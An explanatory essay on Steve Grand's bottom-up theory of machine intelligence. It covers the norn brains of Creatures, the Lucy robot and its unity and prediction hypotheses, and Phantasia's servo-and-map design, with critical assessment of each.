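# Steve Grand's bottom-up theory of machine intelligence

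## Creatures and the case for building minds from simple parts (to 2000)

Steve Grand (born 1958) is a British programmer and roboticist who has spent most of his working life trying to build artificial creatures with minds. In *About me*, he recalls training as a primary school teacher, giving that up, building his first computer in 1978 and teaching himself the rest. He is best known for *Creatures*, a 1996 computer game in which players raise small furry animals called norns, each with a simulated brain, body chemistry and set of genes. In 2000 he received an OBE, a British honour, and published *Creation: Life and How to Make It*, which sets out the theory behind the game. His central claim in the book is that a mind has to arise from a complete creature made of many simple parts, and that nobody can write one down as a program.

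Programmers write most software top-down, deciding what the program should do in each situation and writing a rule for it. A game animal written this way might have a rule that it walks to the nearest food and eats once its hunger passes a certain level. Grand works bottom-up. He writes rules for a nerve cell, a chemical reaction and a gene, connects many copies of each, and lets the animal's behaviour arise from their interaction. A system's behaviour is called emergent when nobody wrote it into any of the parts. A traffic jam, for example, can drift backwards along a road while every car in it drives forwards.

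Artificial life is the study of life by building lifelike systems, usually in software. Its researchers wanted examples of "life-as-it-could-be", a phrase repeated in Times Higher Education's *Scientists who need to get ALife*, to compare with the one kind of life that evolved on Earth. Grand's creatures have drives, which are internal signals such as hunger or loneliness that a creature acts to reduce. He thinks a machine without drives has no reason to do anything. In Salon's *The emotional machine*, he said in 2002 that even if someone built a computer that spoke English, it would have nothing it wanted to say. It also couldn't learn much, because it would have no measure of whether an action had turned out well.

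### The argument of *Creation*

Grand argues that because a human body exchanges atoms with its surroundings throughout life, whatever makes someone the same person as twenty years ago must lie in how the atoms are arranged. *Acuitas Diary #90 (November 2025)* (2025), a blog post by a programmer who signs as Jenny, reconstructs this argument and Grand's resulting definition of life as "patterns that persist by metabolizing and reproducing". By that definition, a pattern in computer memory can be alive, just as one made of carbon can.

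He then argues that an organism has no master controller, only many small parts that respond to local signals. In a passage quoted in the 2think review *Steve Grand*, he writes that a controller in charge of everything would need knowledge that "increases exponentially with the number of components in the system". That is true of a controller that has to track every possible combination of its parts' states. Ten parts that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have over a million. But few controllers work like that. Jenny points out that people seem to have a planning faculty, and that a planner can work from summaries passed up by lower levels. This seems right, and it means Grand's argument warns against one bad design but doesn't prove that a master controller is impossible.

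Grand's favourite slogan is that "there is no such thing as half an organism". In an interview Norm Nason published in 2007 (*Steve Grand*), he explained that life is a property of organisation, so researchers who spend years on memory or vision alone can end up with a part that makes no sense in relation to the whole. But if only the whole creature counts, a failed test gives little clue as to which part was wrong.

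An ordinary computer carries out instructions one after another, whereas the cells of a brain all act at once. Grand told Nason that his job is to get the computer simulating this parallel activity as quickly as possible, and from then on to arrange virtual objects instead of writing procedures. He compared this to a struck bell, whose vibrations interfere with one another. The ones that reinforce each other dominate almost instantly, without any list of rules for choosing the note.

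### Would a simulated mind be a mind?

In *Seduced by the simulated life*, a review of *Creation*, Thimbleby (2001) objected that a simulated railway is not a real railway, and asked why simulated life should be real life. The answer depends largely on what is being simulated. A simulated train carries no passengers, but a simulated pocket calculator does real sums, and Grand's argument requires simulated life and mind to be real in the way those sums are. He counts simulated life as real largely because of how he defines life, and even then norns fit the definition only loosely. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden objected in 2003 that a norn's simulated metabolism regulates its behaviour but does not maintain its body.

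The best-known objection to building minds in software comes from the philosopher John Searle. In his Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for answering notes written in Chinese. The answers are perfect, but the person understands none of them, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Grand told Nason that he partly agreed. He said that copying the outward behaviour of an intelligent system without regard to its internal structure is futile and produces something closer to a portrait than a person. But he denied that the neurons have to be physical. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese, and he thinks that if physical neurons can be conscious collectively, simulated ones can be too.

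The remark about single neurons shows only that a whole can have what its parts lack. To conclude that a simulated brain could be conscious, Grand also has to assume that consciousness depends only on how neurons are organised, not on what they are made of, and that his simulation captures enough of that organisation. Searle had already rejected the first assumption in 1980, when he imagined a man operating water pipes that copied, valve by valve, the firing of a Chinese speaker's neurons, and denied that anything there understood Chinese. Jenny makes the same objection in *Acuitas Diary #90 (November 2025)*, arguing that consciousness is an experience that may need some physical feature of brains, such as their electric fields, and that Grand takes for granted that it is a pattern. He may be right, but building creatures cannot settle the question, because a perfect simulation would behave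 the same either way.

Grand has consistently denied that his creatures, the norns, are conscious, but according to Stanford University's *Creatures*, he told New Scientist in April 2000 that he was "happy to call them alive".

### Inside a norn

Grand, Cliff and Malhotra (1996) describe the design most fully in *Creatures*. Grand had asked Dave Cliff, an artificial-life researcher at the University of Sussex, to evaluate the game. Times Higher Education reported that Cliff found it to be one of the most complex artificial-life environments ever created and joined the project as a consultant.

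A norn's brain has about 1,000 neurons in nine groups called lobes, with roughly 5,000 connections between them. Each neuron holds a number, its state. Incoming signals push the state up or down, and it then drifts back towards a resting level. The neuron sends a signal only while its state is above a threshold.

A norn's brain first selects an object to attend to. One lobe has a cell for each class of object, such as food, toys or other norns, and a cell becomes active when an object of its class is in view. A second lobe adds up these signals over time while its cells suppress one another, and the most active cell determines what the norn looks at. The norn's next action targets that object, so the brain has to deal with only one object at a time.

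The norn's current situation activates cells in the largest lobe, Concept Space, which has 640 cells. Each is wired to between one and four of about 128 inputs covering drives, senses, heard words and the attended object, and it fires only when all of its inputs are active. One cell might stand for being hungry, looking at food and having the food within reach. Since 128 inputs allow about 11 million combinations of four or fewer, 640 cells can cover only a tiny fraction. To compensate, unused connections weaken, detach and reattach elsewhere, while those that reinforcement keeps strengthening stay in place. Grand and colleagues admitted to "a number of problems" with the scheme but judged that on the whole it worked. The scheme also lets a norn generalise, because an unfamiliar situation still activates the cells for any parts of it that the norn has met before.

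The last stage is the Decision lobe, which has 16 cells, one for each possible action. Zucconi, who wrote a detailed guide to the norn's brain, counts only 11 actions that a norn can perform. Each cell adds up the excitatory signals it receives from Concept Space and subtracts the inhibitory ones. The cell with the highest total determines what the norn does, and a ready-made script carries out the action. For example, a norn eats by "pushing" food.

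A simplified chemistry interacts with the brain. Emitters release numbered chemicals when some value in the brain or body changes, reactions convert one chemical into another, and receptors alter the brain or body in response to concentrations. About 320 genes specify the brain and its chemistry. They describe lobes, receptors and reactions rather than traits such as bravery or strength, which have to come from the way those structures work together. Young norns inherit a mixture of both parents' genes, with occasional copying errors and mutations. Some genes switch on only at puberty or in old age.

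### How a norn learns to eat

Two chemical reactions drive the learning:

drive raiser → drive + punishment

drive reducer + drive → reward

An event that makes a drive worse produces punishment. An event that eases a drive produces reward, but only if some of that drive is already present. Reward strengthens excitatory connections and punishment strengthens inhibitory ones. Every connection that carries a signal to the active Decision cell becomes sensitive to the reward and punishment chemicals for a short while afterwards, which links the result to the right action.

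Suppose a hungry norn is standing beside a carrot. The order of events follows the 1996 paper, but the numbers and the simple multiplication are invented for illustration. The norn's hunger is 180 on a scale of 0 to 255. The cell for "hungry, food, near" fires at a strength of 0.7, and its excitatory connection to the "push" cell has a weight of 0.30, so it contributes 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21. The next best action, walking left, totals 0.20, so the norn pushes the carrot, which means it eats the carrot.

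The meal releases 60 units of hunger reducer, which react with 60 units of hunger to produce 60 units of reward. Hunger falls to 120. Eating also raises tiredness a little, which produces 10 units of punishment. By now the sensitivity of the connections has dropped from 1 to 0.5. If a weight changes by 0.005 × chemical × sensitivity, the excitatory weight rises by 0.005 × 60 × 0.5 = 0.15, to 0.45, and an inhibitory weight that began at zero rises to 0.025. The next time the norn faces this situation, "push" scores 0.7 × (0.45 − 0.025), or about 0.30, and comfortably beats walking left.

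Most of that gain fades, because each connection has both a short-term and a long-term weight. The short-term weight jumps after a reward or punishment, the long-term weight follows it slowly, and the two drift back towards each other. A single meal therefore influences the norn strongly for a while but has only a slight permanent effect.

A full norn that eats the same carrot learns something different. The reducer has no hunger to react with, so no reward forms and the 10 units of punishment remain. The "hungry, food, near" cell is inactive, so the punishment affects the connections of broader cells such as "food, near". Over many meals, the specific cell collects mostly reward while the broader one collects a mixture of reward and punishment, and the norn comes to eat when hungry but not when full. This also helps explain the slogan about half an organism, because without the hunger chemical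 eating no longer produces a reward and the brain has nothing to learn from.

### What the norns did, and what the designers supplied

Grand and colleagues offered no experimental results and wrote that sales figures would be their results. They had seen norns apparently cooperate over a ball, and chase scenes that looked like "unrequited love", but could not tell how much of this observers were reading into the behaviour. Grand later told Salon that he had deliberately made norns easy to anthropomorphise, and his mother cried when the program crashed during one courtship.

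Creatures had sold 600,000 copies by the time its sequel appeared in 1998, according to Times Higher Education. Grand put the number of owners at almost a million soon after he received his OBE. These figures show that people enjoyed keeping norns, but they aren't evidence of how the norns' behaviour arose.

Nason read Grand tributes to his method from two well-known admirers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett praised him for modelling "about two levels deeper" than most AI researchers would have advised. Dennett thought the extra detail was worthwhile because it produced realistic side-effects, and he concluded, "Always model more than you think you need." Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, credited Grand with showing academics how to build "a universe of evolving creatures". Neither tribute describes a test, but Dennett's is more useful because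 it can be checked against the design, where a single shower changes a norn's temperature, tiredness and sleepiness together, and each change can alter what the norn does next. The biologist Richard Dawkins, another admirer, was less enthusiastic about the norns themselves. Zucconi reports that in 1998 he called them "more a cunning illusion than living beings".

Grand overstates his case when he writes that none of the norns' behaviour was programmed in and that it was all emergent. The designers wrote the list of actions and the script for each one, and they decided which classes of object exist and what each object does to each drive. They also gave first-generation norns 19 instincts, which Zucconi lists. These are genes that reward or punish the norn, while it sleeps, for particular pairings of situation and action. Eleven of them reward obedience to the player's spoken commands, and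 another teaches the norn to eat food when hungry, so a norn would already have had the lesson with the carrot from its designers.

The reviewer at 2think went to the other extreme and found no emergent properties at all, but norns do show a modest kind of emergence. Although a norn only selects and orders ready-made actions and never invents a new one, no line of code specifies what a particular norn will do next. That depends on the weights shaped by its history and the chemicals in its body at that moment, and the resulting sequences of actions surprised even the people who built it.

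### A ready-made carrot and no imagination

Grand told Nason that he had cheated a lot, because an entertainment product had to work. A norn looking at a carrot receives a signal on its "food" neuron, rather than a million spots of coloured light to sort into objects. Grand estimated that this bypasses 99.9% of the problems of perception. The norns' world was simplified too. *A brief primer on the difference between Albians and Phantasians*, a post by foggygoofball on Grand's forum, notes that no norn ever met an object too heavy to lift. This is a large omission for a theory that minds grow out of a body's dealings with a world, because the designers had already divided that world into kinds of thing. Lucy, the robot Grand built next, had to use a camera.

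The other limit is that a norn's brain has no internal model, a simulation of the world that could run ahead of events or depict things that never happen. A norn reacts to what is in front of it. It cannot picture a carrot that is out of sight, or compare the likely results of two actions before taking one. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine called norns "habit machines" because the connections in a norn's brain record how well an action has gone in the past, but nothing there represents what the action will bring about. Grand told Salon that when he asked himself why norns were not conscious, the first thing he noticed was that they had no imagination. He began looking for the source of imagination with Lucy, and is trying to build it into a new species of creature in Phantasia, a simulation he has been working on since 2011.

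## Lucy the robot: one cortical design, and imagination as prediction (2001–2007)

Lucy was a robot baby orangutan that Grand built at his home near Bristol to find out where imagination comes from. When he spoke to Salon in January 2002, he had been working on Lucy for two years, and it had no brain yet because he was still working out the theory. He was aiming for something like a four-month-old baby. His book *Growing Up With Lucy* (2004) describes the first version.

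Grand gave Nason several reasons for building a physical robot. One, which he called shameful, was that people kept complaining that norns weren't real. It amused him that a metal body satisfied them, since Lucy's neurons were just as virtual as a norn's. A nobler reason was that a designer can easily cheat in a simulation, as Grand had with the norns' "food" neuron, but can't cheat the laws of physics. He said that if a robot doesn't do what its designer expected, the theory was wrong. That goes a little far, because a weak motor or a poor camera can also make a robot fail.

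Grand's most compelling reason for building a robot rather than a simulation was practical. A brain receives messy signals from millions of sensory cells and moves hundreds of muscles against gravity, inertia and friction. Grand thought that simplifying any of this would probably mislead him, and that a simulation detailed enough to avoid that would be harder to build than a robot. The physical world already supplies a robot's light, sound, gravity and friction.

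Lucy's body was cheap, with an orangutan mask, long arms and no legs. *Robots*, Lacey's article for a Cambridge student magazine, lists one camera eye, two ears, touch and temperature sensors, virtual muscles and a voice. The brain had over 50,000 simulated neurons, about fifty times as many as a norn has, and ran on a desk full of computers.

### The unity hypothesis

Different regions of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handle sight, hearing, touch, movement and planning. Grand's unity hypothesis was that these regions all begin as the same general-purpose machine, and that each becomes specialized through the signals it receives. Conscious Robots' *Lucy the Robot* (2007) describes the project's aim as a single neural architecture for hearing, seeing, thinking, feeling and moving.

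In *Growing Up With Lucy*, a 2004 review of the book, Wilcox reports that Grand compared the brain to a Lego house built from variations on one block. Grand compared a simple animal's nervous system to a pile of tangled Christmas tree lights, so a worm might be harder to model than a person. If he was right, one man working alone had a chance, because he had to discover one circuit rather than hundreds.

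The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had already proposed in 1978 that every part of the cortex works on a common principle, with a small column of cells as the unit of computation. Lucy's whole brain had fewer neurons than one bundle of these columns, which contains about 60,000 cells and a thousand times as many connections according to *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012).

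Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot, based his book *On Intelligence* (2004) on Mountcastle's proposal too. He suggested that every region of the cortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next, so he also shared Grand's interest in prediction. But Hawkins thought engineers could build an intelligent cortex without human emotions or a humanlike body, whereas Grand wanted to build the whole creature, including its drives.

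The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from surgery on young animals. Von Melchner and colleagues reported in 2000 that they had redirected nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes into the pathway that normally carries sound to the auditory cortex, and cut off the sound signals. The auditory cortex then developed a map of the visual field and cells that responded to edges at particular angles, and the ferrets could use this cortex for visual tasks. Métin and Frost had found similar cells in 1989 after routing visual signals to the touch cortex of hamsters.

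This is roughly what Grand would have predicted, but Dean and colleagues note that the arrangement of edge angles was less orderly in the rewired ferrets than in a normal visual cortex, perhaps because the tissue kept a bias from its original job. The experiments also don't show what the common mechanism is. In 2011, Saxe and colleagues found that several different learning algorithms produced similar results, with none clearly better than the others, and they limited their claim to the areas that first receive signals from the senses.

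The case is weaker outside those areas. Cell types and densities differ enough across the cortex that anatomists use them to draw borders between regions. The front of the brain, which organises actions around goals, may also need a more sophisticated kind of computation than the sensory areas. Dean and colleagues still favour a single algorithm, with qualifications.

Newer evidence suggests that adult cortex does not easily change its function. Schone and colleagues, in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), scanned three adults before they lost an arm and for up to five years afterwards. When the patients tried to move their missing fingers, the hand region responded much as it had before, and the neighbouring lip region had not taken it over. The ferrets had their surgery as newborns, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that incoming signals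 can shape a region early in life but are much less able to change it later.

Lacey describes Grand's ideal as a machine that organises itself "with only sensory information as a guide", but even a newborn brain has more help than that. Chemical gradients steer growing nerve fibres to roughly the right places, and spontaneous bursts of activity in the retina help to form the visual map before the eyes open. The bursts fit Grand's proposal that the brain generates something like a television test card, which it uses to wire itself up and later, during sleep, to maintain the wiring. They are good evidence for an early test card, but not for the idea that dreams maintain the wiring.

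Lucy hardly tested the unity hypothesis. Lacey reports that Grand programmed separate areas of the brain with individual functions. One of them modelled the superior colliculus, a structure that helps direct the eyes and isn't part of the cortex. A proper test would have started with identical blocks, fed images to some and sounds or muscle signals to others, and checked whether they became different machines. Grand came closer to such a test in Phantasia, where he tried to build all the maps to the same scheme.

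### Coordinate transforms and the banana

Grand did think he was getting somewhere with coordinate transforms, which convert a position from one frame of reference to another. Suppose Lucy's eye is turned 20° to the right, and the image of a banana falls 15° to the left of the centre of its view. Counting right as positive, the direction of the banana from the head is:

eye angle + retinal angle = 20° − 15° = 5°

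The banana is therefore 5° to the right of straight ahead. If the eye swings 20° further right, the image slides to 35° left of centre, but the sum is still 5°. The banana's position in head-centred coordinates stays the same even though its image has moved 20° across the retina.

Pointing takes more steps. If the head is turned 30° to the left, the banana's direction from the body is 5° − 30° = −25°, or 25° to the left. The angle from the shoulder is different again. If the banana is 60 cm away and the right shoulder is 15 cm from the midline, the arm has to point about 37° to the left. This last step depends on distance, which an animal can judge partly by comparing the views from its two eyes, but Lucy had only one eye.

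Grand wanted large patterns of nerve activity to do this calculation, which a programmer would do with a few lines of trigonometry. In a cortical map, position on the sheet carries meaning, so a patch of active neurons can represent the direction of the banana, and sliding the patch across the sheet adds the angle of the eye. Real brains have cells suited to this kind of calculation. In the 1980s, Richard Andersen and colleagues found neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys whose response to a spot on the retina varies in strength with the direction of the eye.

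Grand's bolder idea was that a chain of such transforms could turn any view of a banana into one standard view. Suppose a banana in a flat picture has its centre at (10, 6) and one tip at (14, 9). Subtracting the centre puts the tip at (4, 3), which is 5 units from the middle. Dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6), and turning the picture by about 37° to cancel the banana's tilt gives (1, 0). If the same banana appears larger, in another place and at another tilt, its tip still ends up at (1, 0), so one stored pattern can match all these views. Wilcox calls the result, which no longer depends on position, size or rotation, the "visual essence" of an object.

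This approach has two problems. First, the system has to know the banana's position, size and tilt before it can subtract them, and those are hard to measure for an object it hasn't yet picked out from the background. It could try many combinations until one fits, but that takes a lot of neurons. Second, a banana seen end-on has a different outline from one seen from the side, and shifting, scaling and turning a flat image can't convert one into the other. Grand hoped for a form that looked the same from all angles, which requires a brain to have either several stored views or some knowledge of the banana's solid shape.

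Igor Aleksander, an emeritus professor of neural systems engineering at Imperial College London, raised an objection about anatomy in Times Higher Education's *Man in the street sheds light on AI* (2004). Grand had tried to explain how V1 and V2, the earliest visual areas of the cortex, might represent a solid, integrated world. Aleksander replied that the prevailing view, based on work by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, placed this ability in later regions, where signals from motor areas can help compensate for movements of the eyes, head and body. He called his own objection nit-picking and the book a delight. The objection is about where the transforms happen, so it doesn't challenge Grand's general idea.

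Grand later described visual processing in a way that fits this better. In *Self organizing maps*, a forum thread started by foggygoofball, he wrote that he believes the primary visual cortex arranges features first by location and then by edge angle. Later maps depend less and less on location, until one might arrange vegetables with the nasty ones on the left and the nice ones on the right.

### From a late signal to an imagined world

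Grand thought the transforms were highly relevant to what he called the virtual world generator, the part of the mind that norns lacked. His argument for its existence begins with the point that an event is over by the time a brain has processed it and become aware of it.

Suppose a ball is flying towards someone at 10 metres per second, and the brain takes 0.1 seconds to work out where it is. When the person sees the ball 6 metres away, it is really 5 metres away. If the hand takes another 0.2 seconds to get into position, the ball will by then have reached:

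6 − 10 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 3 metres

A catcher who reaches for where the ball appears to be will miss. Grand concluded that an animal in a fast-moving world has to act on predictions, and that the brain makes them by simulating the animal's surroundings slightly ahead of the signals from the senses.

He argued that an animal with a simulation like this can also run it further forward to make plans, change the starting conditions to ask "what if?", simulate the view from someone else's position, or depict things that don't exist. He allowed that these extra uses may have been a lucky accident. He also thought that every cortical map has to be active all the time, and that a map with no signals it needs to process generates its own. This was his explanation for daydreams and the monologue in people's heads. He said that the simulated world is the one people are conscious of, and that consciousness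 emerges from "a particular kind of simulation".

Later experiments support the early steps well. Blom and colleagues, in *Predictions drive neural representations of visual events ahead of incoming sensory information* (2020), recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while an object appeared to move. The visual system represented the object's next position before signals from that position could have arrived. When the object failed to appear there, the brain briefly represented it anyway. Findling and colleagues, in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (2025), trained mice on a task in which a pattern was more likely to appear on one side than the other. They detected the animals' expectations in at least 20 to 30 per cent of brain regions, including early visual areas. However, an expectation about left or right is much simpler than a simulated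 world.

The move from prediction to imagination is plausible but less secure. The philosopher Rick Grush made a similar move in his 2004 emulation theory, which *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* extends from motor control to imagery and perception. In this theory, the brain has a model of the body and its surroundings that normally runs alongside them, and imagery occurs when the model runs on its own. But while predicting a ball's movement for a third of a second requires only its position and speed, imagining what a friend will think of a present requires knowledge of the friend. The argument from delay does not explain where that knowledge comes from.

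Grand's claim that people consciously experience the world slightly ahead of their senses is more doubtful. David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski tested a related idea in 2000 by showing people a moving ring and a brief flash. People saw the ring ahead of the flash, as they would if the brain were predicting its position. But when the ring reversed direction at the moment of the flash, they saw it displaced in the new direction, which the brain could not have predicted. Eagleman and Sejnowski concluded that what people see at a given moment depends partly on what happens in the next 80 milliseconds or so. If so, the brain still constructs conscious vision, as Grand thinks, but it finishes at least some of the construction after the event.

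Consciousness would not follow even if every earlier step were correct. A radar that tracks aircraft predicts where they will be, but few people think it has experiences. The cerebellum helps predict the results of movements, yet people born without one are conscious. Grand therefore needs a further premise about which simulations are conscious and why. The closest he came to one with Nason was to say that imagination requires sensory signals flowing up to fuse with signals of attention or will flowing down. That describes a kind of wiring but does not explain why a brain wired this way would have experiences.

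He also speculated that this wiring evolved after the first mammals, so that a rat might be conscious while a bat is not. He admitted he wasn't sure of his facts, and the example is poor. He had just said that elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees probably all have the necessary structures. Bats are more closely related to dolphins than rats are, and the elephant line split off before the lines of the other animals separated. If elephants, dolphins and chimpanzees inherited the wiring from a common ancestor, bats should have inherited it too.

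### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks had built robots at MIT since the 1980s on nearly the opposite principle. He agreed with Grand that intelligence needs a body and that researchers should build complete creatures. But his early robots, such as the six-legged Genghis, used layers of simple behaviours instead of a central model of the world. Each behaviour connected sensors to motors fairly directly, and a higher layer could override a lower one. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model", so a robot should keep looking at the world instead of storing a copy of it.

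His approach also offers a way of catching balls without a simulation. McLeod and Dienes found in 1996 that fielders who run to catch a high ball adjust their speed to keep its image rising in a particular way. If they manage this, they reach the place where the ball comes down without having worked out where that is. Grand's argument from delay therefore doesn't hold for all fast actions, because some need only a rule for responding to what is seen. The argument is stronger for planning, which Genghis couldn't do even though it could walk over rough ground. An animal choosing between two routes it can't see, for example, can't get the answer from its senses.

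### What Lucy could do

Lucy could tell a banana from an apple and point at the banana. Grand told Nason that it could recognise bananas "on a good day", and added, "Big deal." He said that a few lines of code that look for something yellow would do almost as well, and that simulating thousands of complex neural columns to recognise the shape seemed like overkill. He also thought his methods "almost certainly" didn't match anything in the mammalian brain. According to How We Get To Next's *The Brain in the Machine*, Lucy could follow people with its eyes as they moved around a room, and Grand rated it about as intelligent as a frog. That rating was too high, since a frog can find and catch its own food.

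Lacey reports that Grand had to build in the preference for bananas, and admitted that Lucy pointed at them because he had wired it to. So the robot did not want a banana the way a hungry norn wants a carrot. Grand claimed that Lucy started out knowing nothing about either fruit and had to learn to tell them apart, and that this showed neural circuits organising themselves. It may have, but there are no published success rates, and no results for unfamiliar bananas or bananas seen from unusual angles, which would have tested the idea of a standard view.

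Wilcox called Lucy one of the most advanced research robots in existence, but noted that Grand had released neither code nor technical papers. A reader named gwernol replied under her review that someone with time to write two books had time to write one paper, and that the public shouldn't fund work it couldn't examine. By then Grand was living on the last of a fellowship from NESTA, a British fund for science and the arts. For much of the project, he had expected to run out of savings. According to the Creatures Wiki, he had put Lucy on hold by 28 July 2005 until he could find more money.

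The wiki also quotes him as saying, "Lucy's stupid – but then so was Einstein at three weeks old." The comparison suggests that Lucy would outgrow its limits as a baby does, but Grand had yet to show that its brain could develop any further. In *Robot Visions*, Castaneda and Suchman (2014) examine how Lucy combines the figures of primate, child and robot, and how Grand presents the robot as a model of animal and, he hopes, human thought.

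Grand's answer to experts who doubted his account of the brain was that their own theories had failed. In *The Strong Possibility That We've Got Everything Horribly Wrong* (Grand, 2007), he imagines scientists studying a mysterious array of three kinds of flickering element. They find that one kind is more active near the top, that neighbours tend to change together, and that one kind is often inactive when another is active. None of this makes sense until someone tells them that the array is a television screen. The elements are red, green and blue dots, and the blue ones are more active at the top because the sky is usually there. Grand thought neuroscientists were in the same position, with many measurements but the wrong idea of what the whole system was doing.

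The analogy explains well why more measurements might not be enough, but it doesn't support Grand's theory. Someone who knows what picture is on the screen can predict which dots will light up next, and Lucy produced no comparable predictions about real neurons. In the same essay, Grand remembers navigating for his father as a child from the wrong page of a map. Enough landmarks happened to match that neither of them noticed for half an hour. A robot that recognises a banana is similarly weak evidence for the theory behind it, because someone could build one from many theories of the brain, including wrong ones.

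## Phantasia: a brain made of maps and servos (2011–2026)

After Lucy, Grand went back to software. In 2011 he raised money on Kickstarter for *Grandroids*, an artificial-life game later renamed *Phantasia*. In *Φαντασία*, his introduction to the project, he explains that the ancient Greeks used this word for imagination, and that he wants to know how mere neurons and chemicals can imagine the future. His new creatures, the phantasians, look a little like alpacas and live near a fictional English village.

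Grand has not finished the game. In *Er, unexpected snag!*, an undated post apparently from early 2026, he wrote from hospital before heart surgery that there was "still no new build", but that he would complete the project. An earlier post, *Welcome back part 4*, reports a couple of natural births but calls the creatures "still very stupid". They tended to stand still until they starved. Grand blamed the tuning of the many factors that control their attention, impulses and learning. He may be right, but a design fault would produce much the same behaviour.

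A phantasian has a more realistic body than a norn. It walks by pulling on 34 pairs of simulated muscles, and falls over if it gets its steps wrong. The lesson on organs on the Phantasia website describes some cheats. Extra forces help the creature balance, it gets some help in working out where it is, and it receives a short description of each object instead of an image. In *Copypasta from an ongoing conversation about my brain model*, Grand, posting as steve, says this description consists of five numbers. Similar plants have similar numbers, so a phantasian that knows one plant can guess whether another is edible. This bypasses most of vision, but it bypasses less than a norn's "food" neuron did, because a phantasian still has to learn which patterns mean food.

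Most of the drives now have a comfort zone in the middle, according to the chemistry lesson on the Phantasia site. For example, a low level of one chemical means boredom, and a high level means over-excitement. The creature tries to learn how to bring each drive back to its comfort zone, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature.

### From an autopilot to a map

A thermostat is a simple servo, a control loop that acts to reduce the difference between a current state and a desired one. Grand thinks a brain is a large community of servos, and in the forum thread that foggygoofball started, he explains the idea with an aircraft's autopilot. Each servo sets the goal of the one below it:

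heading → angle of bank → rate of roll → aileron angle

The ailerons are the flaps on the wings that make a plane roll. Suppose a plane is heading 30° east of north and should be flying north. The heading servo might set a goal of banking 20° to the left. Because the wings are level, the bank servo sets a goal of rolling left at 5° per second, and the roll servo moves the ailerons until the plane rolls at that rate. As the bank approaches 20°, the required rate of roll falls to zero. As the heading approaches north, so does the required bank, and the plane levels out. Other servos stop the nose from dropping and the plane from skidding sideways, and none of the servos follows a scripted sequence for the turn.

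An autopilot usually has a separate sensor for each of these quantities, but Grand's servos derive the more abstract states from simpler ones, as a navigator could work out a heading by adding up every turn since take-off. Information about the current state, which Grand calls yin, therefore flows up the hierarchy, while goals, which he calls yang, flow down it. He thinks this two-way flow closely resembles the wiring of the cortex.

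An autopilot can mostly decide what to do by subtraction. If the eyes point at one angle and should point at another, the difference shows which way to turn them and roughly how hard. Hunger is harder to deal with because, as Grand points out, a person may have to cook a meal or phone for a pizza, and subtraction can't produce either plan. He therefore replaces the subtraction with a map, on which yin and yang are two points, like pins marking a traveller's position and destination.

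Suppose that a phantasian has a map of its surroundings, with invented coordinates. It is standing at (2, 2) and there is a mushroom at (8, 2), so:

yang − yin = (8, 2) − (2, 2) = (6, 0)

A servo that only subtracts would move the creature straight towards the mushroom, so if a wall crosses the direct path at x = 5 and ends at y = 5, the creature would walk into it and stay there. A map that includes the wall can find a route through (5, 6). The creature first moves by (3, 4) and then by (3, −4), covering 10 units rather than 6. At each stage, the map sends a goal to the walking map below it, where position stands for speed and rate of turn. The first goal might be (0.5, −0.4), meaning a moderate speed and a left turn. Once yin reaches (8, 2), the two points coincide, and the map only has to keep them together.

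Each map also has an affect layer, which learns how good or bad the creature tends to feel in each of the map's states. Grand compares it to contour lines. While the creature is hungry, the mushroom at (8, 2) might have a value of 0.7, a shady spot at (1, 9) a value of 0.3, and a cliff edge at (9, 9) a value of −0.8. The mushroom has the highest value, so it becomes the map's own candidate for a goal. A higher map may send down a different goal, such as the shady spot, which sometimes overrides the map's own. At the top of the hierarchy is a servo whose permanent goal is for the creature to be warm, safe, well fed and socially satisfied.

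The best-documented part of the system controls where a phantasian looks. *Seeing through digital eyes*, by foggygoofball, describes it, and Grand found no mistakes in the account. Nine small routines called daemons score nearby objects for qualities such as closeness and movement, and the creature looks at the object with the highest total. One daemon favours anything that is acting on something else, which should help a phantasian learn by watching others. Three maps then control the eyes, head and body. If a noise comes from far to the right, the eye map turns the eyes as far as they comfortably go. Holding them there is tiring, so the eye map sends an increasingly strong goal to the head map. The head turns and the eyes relax. If the head would also have to stay twisted, the body turns as well.

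### Learning from one example

A phantasian can't wait to see thousands of mushrooms before learning what one is. Grand wants it to learn from a single experience, as people do when they fall off a stool, and without forgetting something else in the process. His procedure has four steps:

1. The map presents a new pattern to all its cells. Each cell responds more strongly the better its current inputs match the pattern.
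2. The cells that are still free move their inputs towards the pattern, and those that match best move fastest.
3. The map repeats the pattern until one cell matches it almost perfectly. This cell fires strongly and locks, so that its inputs can no longer move.
4. When another pattern arrives, a locked cell may already match it. Otherwise the free cells race again. The losers of the first race have already moved some way towards the first pattern, so similar patterns tend to end up near each other.

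Grand borrowed the idea of arranging things by similarity from the maps of the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen. In these maps, the cell that best matches an example moves slightly towards it and pulls its neighbours along. If a cell moves 5% of the remaining distance each time, it covers 90% of the original distance after 45 repetitions. Grand's map completes its repetitions in a few milliseconds, before the next experience arrives. "One-shot" therefore means that the map learns from a single experience, though it makes many adjustments to do so. The lock protects the result from later experiences.

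Grand also contrasts his cells with the many neural networks in which the wiring stays fixed and learning changes the strength, or weight, of each connection. His cells instead have movable "feelers", one for each map below. A cell that recognises carrots might have one feeler at the position for orange on a colour map and another at the position for long and thin on a shape map. The closer a feeler is to the active point, the stronger the signal it picks up. This makes a cell's meaning easy to read. Feelers are still similar to weights, though, because each feeler's position is a pair of adjustable numbers. Engineers have also used cells that respond according to distance from a stored point since the 1980s.

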